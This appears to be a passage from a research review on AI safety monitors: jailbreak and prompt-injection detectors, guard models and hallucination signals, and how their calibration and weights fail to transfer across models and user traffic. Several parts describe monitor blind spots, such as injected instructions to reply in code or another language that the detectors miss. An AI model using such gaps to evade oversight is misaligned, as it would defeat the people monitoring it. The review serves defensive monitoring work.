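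The gap between Llama and Qwen appears within each attack, so it does not come from mixing different attacks. The margin's AUROC for single attacks was between 0.920 and 0.977 on Llama and between 0.516 and 0.595 on Qwen. Two of the Llama figures are rough because those attacks succeeded only three and five times. The single-attack figures also can't show a reversal, because Park and colleagues oriented each one so that a higher value means better separation.

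The scale of the signal also changed. Just before the first token of the answer, the margin averaged 1.45 on Llama and 11.97 on Qwen for multi-turn attacks, and 6.38 and 12.89 for harmless requests in the same format. A threshold halfway between the two Llama averages, at about 3.9, would be far below both Qwen averages.

Park and colleagues also applied one fixed rule to every model, stopping the answer unless refusal words overtook compliance words within the first five tokens. The rule cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. Almost all of this reduction came from two of the three attacks. The rule reduced the success rate of an attack that uses a story template from 80% to zero on Mistral, but it made no difference to the multi-turn attack on any of the four models. It stopped none of the plain harmless requests but 46% of those written in the format of an attack.

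Song and colleagues' belief tracker, described earlier, had similarly mixed results across models and problem sets.

### Signals that reverse direction

A reversed signal is worse than a weak one, because the monitor adds evidence it should subtract. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) reports reversals in monitoring agents, language models that act by calling software tools. A smaller open model read each proposed call and produced several signals. One was a verdict, the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the call was correct. Another was the probability it gave to the exact values in the call, such as a date or an amount.

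A high probability for the values usually suggests that the call is right, but it is a sign of an error where agents tend to fill in common values by mistake. For example, a customer might ask for a table for eleven and the agent might book one for two. The smaller model may assign "2" a higher probability than "11", because most bookings are for small groups. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers must set the sign of each signal from labelled examples of the new kind of task and never copy it from another.

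The strength of the signals also depended on the task. The verdict had an AUROC of 0.894 on AppWorld, a set of programming tasks in simulated apps, but 0.517 when the user had left out a detail that the call required. A yes-or-no verdict on the whole call apparently doesn't detect when just one value is invented.

Zhao and colleagues combined the signals by replacing each reading with its rank, reversing the ranks of any signal that pointed the wrong way, and averaging them. They report that a logistic regression did no better than this average. The combined score's AUROC was never more than 0.019 below that of the best available score on each task, while the AUROC from relying on one signal throughout could fall 0.17 or 0.18 below it.

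Those figures somewhat overstate how well rank averaging works. On the calls with a missing detail, logistic regression reached 0.697 and the plain rank average only about 0.62. The largest shortfall of 0.019 seems to use the logistic regression result for that task. With the plain rank average, it would be about 0.08, still less than half the largest shortfall of a single signal.

### New attacks and new users

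Safety detectors face a particular difficulty because attackers change their methods to avoid them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the model will read. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on a standard benchmark, then left it unchanged for other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the attack. On the attacks they missed, their average stated probability of an attack never exceeded about 1%.

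A confident miss can outweigh several correct alarms in a log-odds sum. Suppose 10% of documents contain an injection. For a document that does, two signals with likelihood ratios of 6 and 4 raise the estimated probability to 73%. A detector calibrated on a balanced set then gives the same document a 1% chance of containing an injection. Taken at face value, this result divides the odds by 99, and the combined probability falls to 2.6%.

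The correct adjustment could be close to zero. If the detector misses 97% of attacks of this kind and passes 99% of harmless documents, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.99, or 0.98, and the risk should stay at 72%. Limiting the ratio to no less than 1/20, as in the earlier example, would help, but the score would still fall to 12%.

All three detectors missed hidden instructions that changed the model's behaviour without containing anything harmful, such as an order to reply in code or in another language. Biswas attributes this to the detectors relying on harmful wording rather than on the presence of an instruction. Other signals that rely on harmful wording would probably miss the same attacks, so adding them wouldn't help much.

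Standard calibration tests can miss the problem. On one set of hidden instructions, which contained scams and misinformation, a detector from Meta had a calibration error of only 0.062, but Biswas calculated an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. The attacks had little influence on the overall figure because they made up only 7% of the set (60 attacks and 778 harmless documents).

The figure for attacks alone is not a fair test of calibration, though. A score that gave every document a 7% chance of containing an attack would be perfectly calibrated on this set, yet its error on the attacks alone would be 0.93. For fusion, the error that matters is the error in log-odds. If a detector gives each document in a group a 0.1% chance of containing an attack and 7% of them do, the gap is about 7 percentage points, but the detector's odds are too low by a factor of 75, and the log-odds sum includes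 that whole factor.

A change in harmless traffic can distort a detector's weight even if the attacks stay the same. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that use a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safety training. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the model it monitored.

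On Llama 2, MTK flagged 96.5% of attacks on average and 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. At the intended 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm would multiply the odds of an attack by about 19, but at the rate seen on real traffic it multiplies them by only about 4. The alarm's log-odds weight should therefore fall from 2.96 to 1.41.

Tehabsim and colleagues found that resetting the thresholds on real traffic brought false alarms closer to the target, but that some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of certain kinds. They also changed the reference prompts that some detectors use for comparison, and found that adding examples of one kind of attack could improve detection of that kind but worsen detection of others. A developer who updates a detector's reference prompts therefore has to measure its weight again, even if the monitored model and its users haven't changed.

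The best detector can also depend on the test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared simple word-based classifiers with larger neural ones. The neural classifiers did best on familiar data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, but a word-based classifier was competitive on a benchmark of especially difficult cases. Adding a score for structural signs, such as text that imitates a system prompt, gave small gains in only some tests.

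Results for two guard models in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* show how hard it is to predict which signals will carry over. On the artificial conversations, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had almost the same AUROC, 0.996 and 0.992, which would have given a developer no reason to weight them differently. On the human-written attacks, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997.

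### The case for reusing weights

Some scores carry over. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained a small neural network to detect hallucinations from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. They trained it on chat, summarization, question answering and turning data into text. They tested it on these four groups of tasks and six others, including mathematics, programming and world knowledge, with a single threshold for all ten.

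HALT matched or beat Lettuce, a text-based detector about 30 times its size, on a version of F1 that gives each group of tasks equal weight. Its advantage was largest on reasoning tasks, which its training data didn't include. This is good evidence that patterns in token probabilities can indicate errors on unfamiliar tasks. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so length doesn't fully explain the result.

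However, Shapiro and colleagues chose the threshold and the final version of the network using validation data from all ten groups. The validation and test examples for the six new groups came from different datasets, which reduces but does not remove the problem. They also trained a separate detector for each language model, so their results support reusing a detector across tasks but not across models. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from about 40% in some groups to about 95% in another. One threshold may give reasonable decisions across that range, but calculating a probability would still require a different base rate for each group.

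The main version of HALT also reads the answer in both directions, so it has to wait until the model has finished. A version that reads only forwards, as a live monitor must, had an average F1 of 0.543, compared with 0.630 for the main version.

Zhao and colleagues found that the verdict carried over fairly well between agents. On one set of tool-calling tasks, it predicted the correctness of every agent they tested with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.77, and replacing the model that gave the verdict changed the results by only about 0.02. In another test, they fitted a calibrator on other datasets and got an AUROC of 0.836 on programming problems. Because AUROC measures only ranking, this result does not show that the probabilities carried over.

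Simple weights may also carry over better than finely tuned ones, because they are less likely to fit the quirks of one data set. Park and colleagues found a related effect when they chose words for their signal automatically from labelled answers. The word lists had an AUROC of about 0.93 on the kind of data they came from, but only about 0.65 on other attacks and models. Many of the words, such as "phishing" and "rootkit", described the topics of particular attacks.

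To see how much a developer might gain or lose with equal weights, suppose two signals are independent within the risky outputs and within the safe ones, and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. On the original task, the averages for risky and safe outputs differ by 1 standard deviation for signal A and 0.6 for signal B. On a new task, signal A changes while signal B stays the same.

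| Signal A on the new task | Old tuned weights | Equal weights | Equal weights, signs corrected | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (1.0) | 0.795 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| Weaker (0.2) | 0.633 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.673 |
| Reversed (−0.5) | 0.466 | 0.520 | 0.709 | 0.710 |

In the table, equal weights lower AUROC by 0.007 if nothing changes and raise it by 0.022 if signal A becomes weaker. Correcting the sign of a reversed signal raises AUROC much more, by about 0.19, and after that the exact weights hardly matter.

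Equal weights work well in this example partly because both signals are useful. Adding five useless signals, with equal weight, to one with an AUROC of 0.760 lowers the combined AUROC to 0.614. So a developer who uses equal weights still has to check that each signal works.

Ranks protect against changes of scale, such as the difference between Llama and Qwen in the word margin. If every reading on a new model is ten points higher, the ranks stay the same. But a rank depends on the other outputs in the comparison. The highest 1% of a day's readings get the same ranks whether the day included a hundred harmful outputs or none. So a rank average is suitable for choosing which outputs to review first, but not for estimating how many are harmful.

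### What to re-estimate first

An operator who moves a monitor to a new service can update it in stages, starting with the base rate. Updating the base rate needs the fewest labels and corrects every score at once. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen outputs are risky, the base rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%, which is an uncertainty of about half a unit of log-odds either way. The sample has to be random because outputs the monitor has already flagged would give far too high an estimate.

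It is also possible to estimate the base rate without labels if a detector's error rates haven't changed:

base rate = (share of outputs flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The moderate detector, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, should flag 11% of outputs when the base rate is 2%. But if the FPR has risen to 40%, the detector will flag 40.4% of outputs, and the formula will give a base rate of 61%. An operator can check for this error by applying the formula to several detectors. If they give very different answers, at least one detector's error rates have probably changed.

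The operator can next check the sign of each signal by calculating whether its AUROC on the new outputs is above or below 0.5. For a signal with a true AUROC of 0.7, about 20 risky and 20 safe outputs are usually enough, so the sample from the first stage may already be large enough. A weaker signal with an AUROC of 0.6 needs about 70 of each. If the direction is still unclear, the safest choice is to give the signal a weight of zero until there are more labels.

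After checking the signs, the operator can recalibrate each signal separately. The false-positive rate is easy to measure because almost all ordinary traffic is safe. At a base rate of 2%, the share of outputs that the moderate detector flags is within about one percentage point of its false-positive rate. A jump in that rate from 11% to 40% would therefore be obvious within a day, and labeling a few dozen flagged outputs would show whether they were false alarms.

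In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, one version of the neural network flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats in a sample when it used the threshold from the benchmark. Raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 removed all the false alarms, and the network still caught every attack in the benchmark's test set. The result is probably a little optimistic, since the researchers counted false alarms on the same chats that they used to set the new threshold.

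The true-positive rate takes longer to measure because risky outputs are rare. If the moderate detector flags 12 of 20 risky outputs, its true-positive rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the weight of an alarm would then be between 1.28 and 2.09. If the operator misses a rise in the false-positive rate to 40%, the weight is off by 1.39, which is more than the width of that range, so it makes sense to correct the false-positive rate first. A random sample may contain no deliberate attacks, so the operator also needs a set of test attacks and has to add new kinds as they appear.

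Refitting the joint weights comes last because it needs the most data. Keeping the old relative weights and fitting only a tempering factor and a constant needs less data, but it can't reduce the influence of one unreliable signal alone.

Once the operator has a few hundred risky outputs, they can refit all the weights with a penalty for moving away from the old ones, so that a weight changes only when the new data strongly support the change. The operator should then compare the old and new scores on labelled outputs not used in the fitting, and keep the old weights if the new ones do no better.
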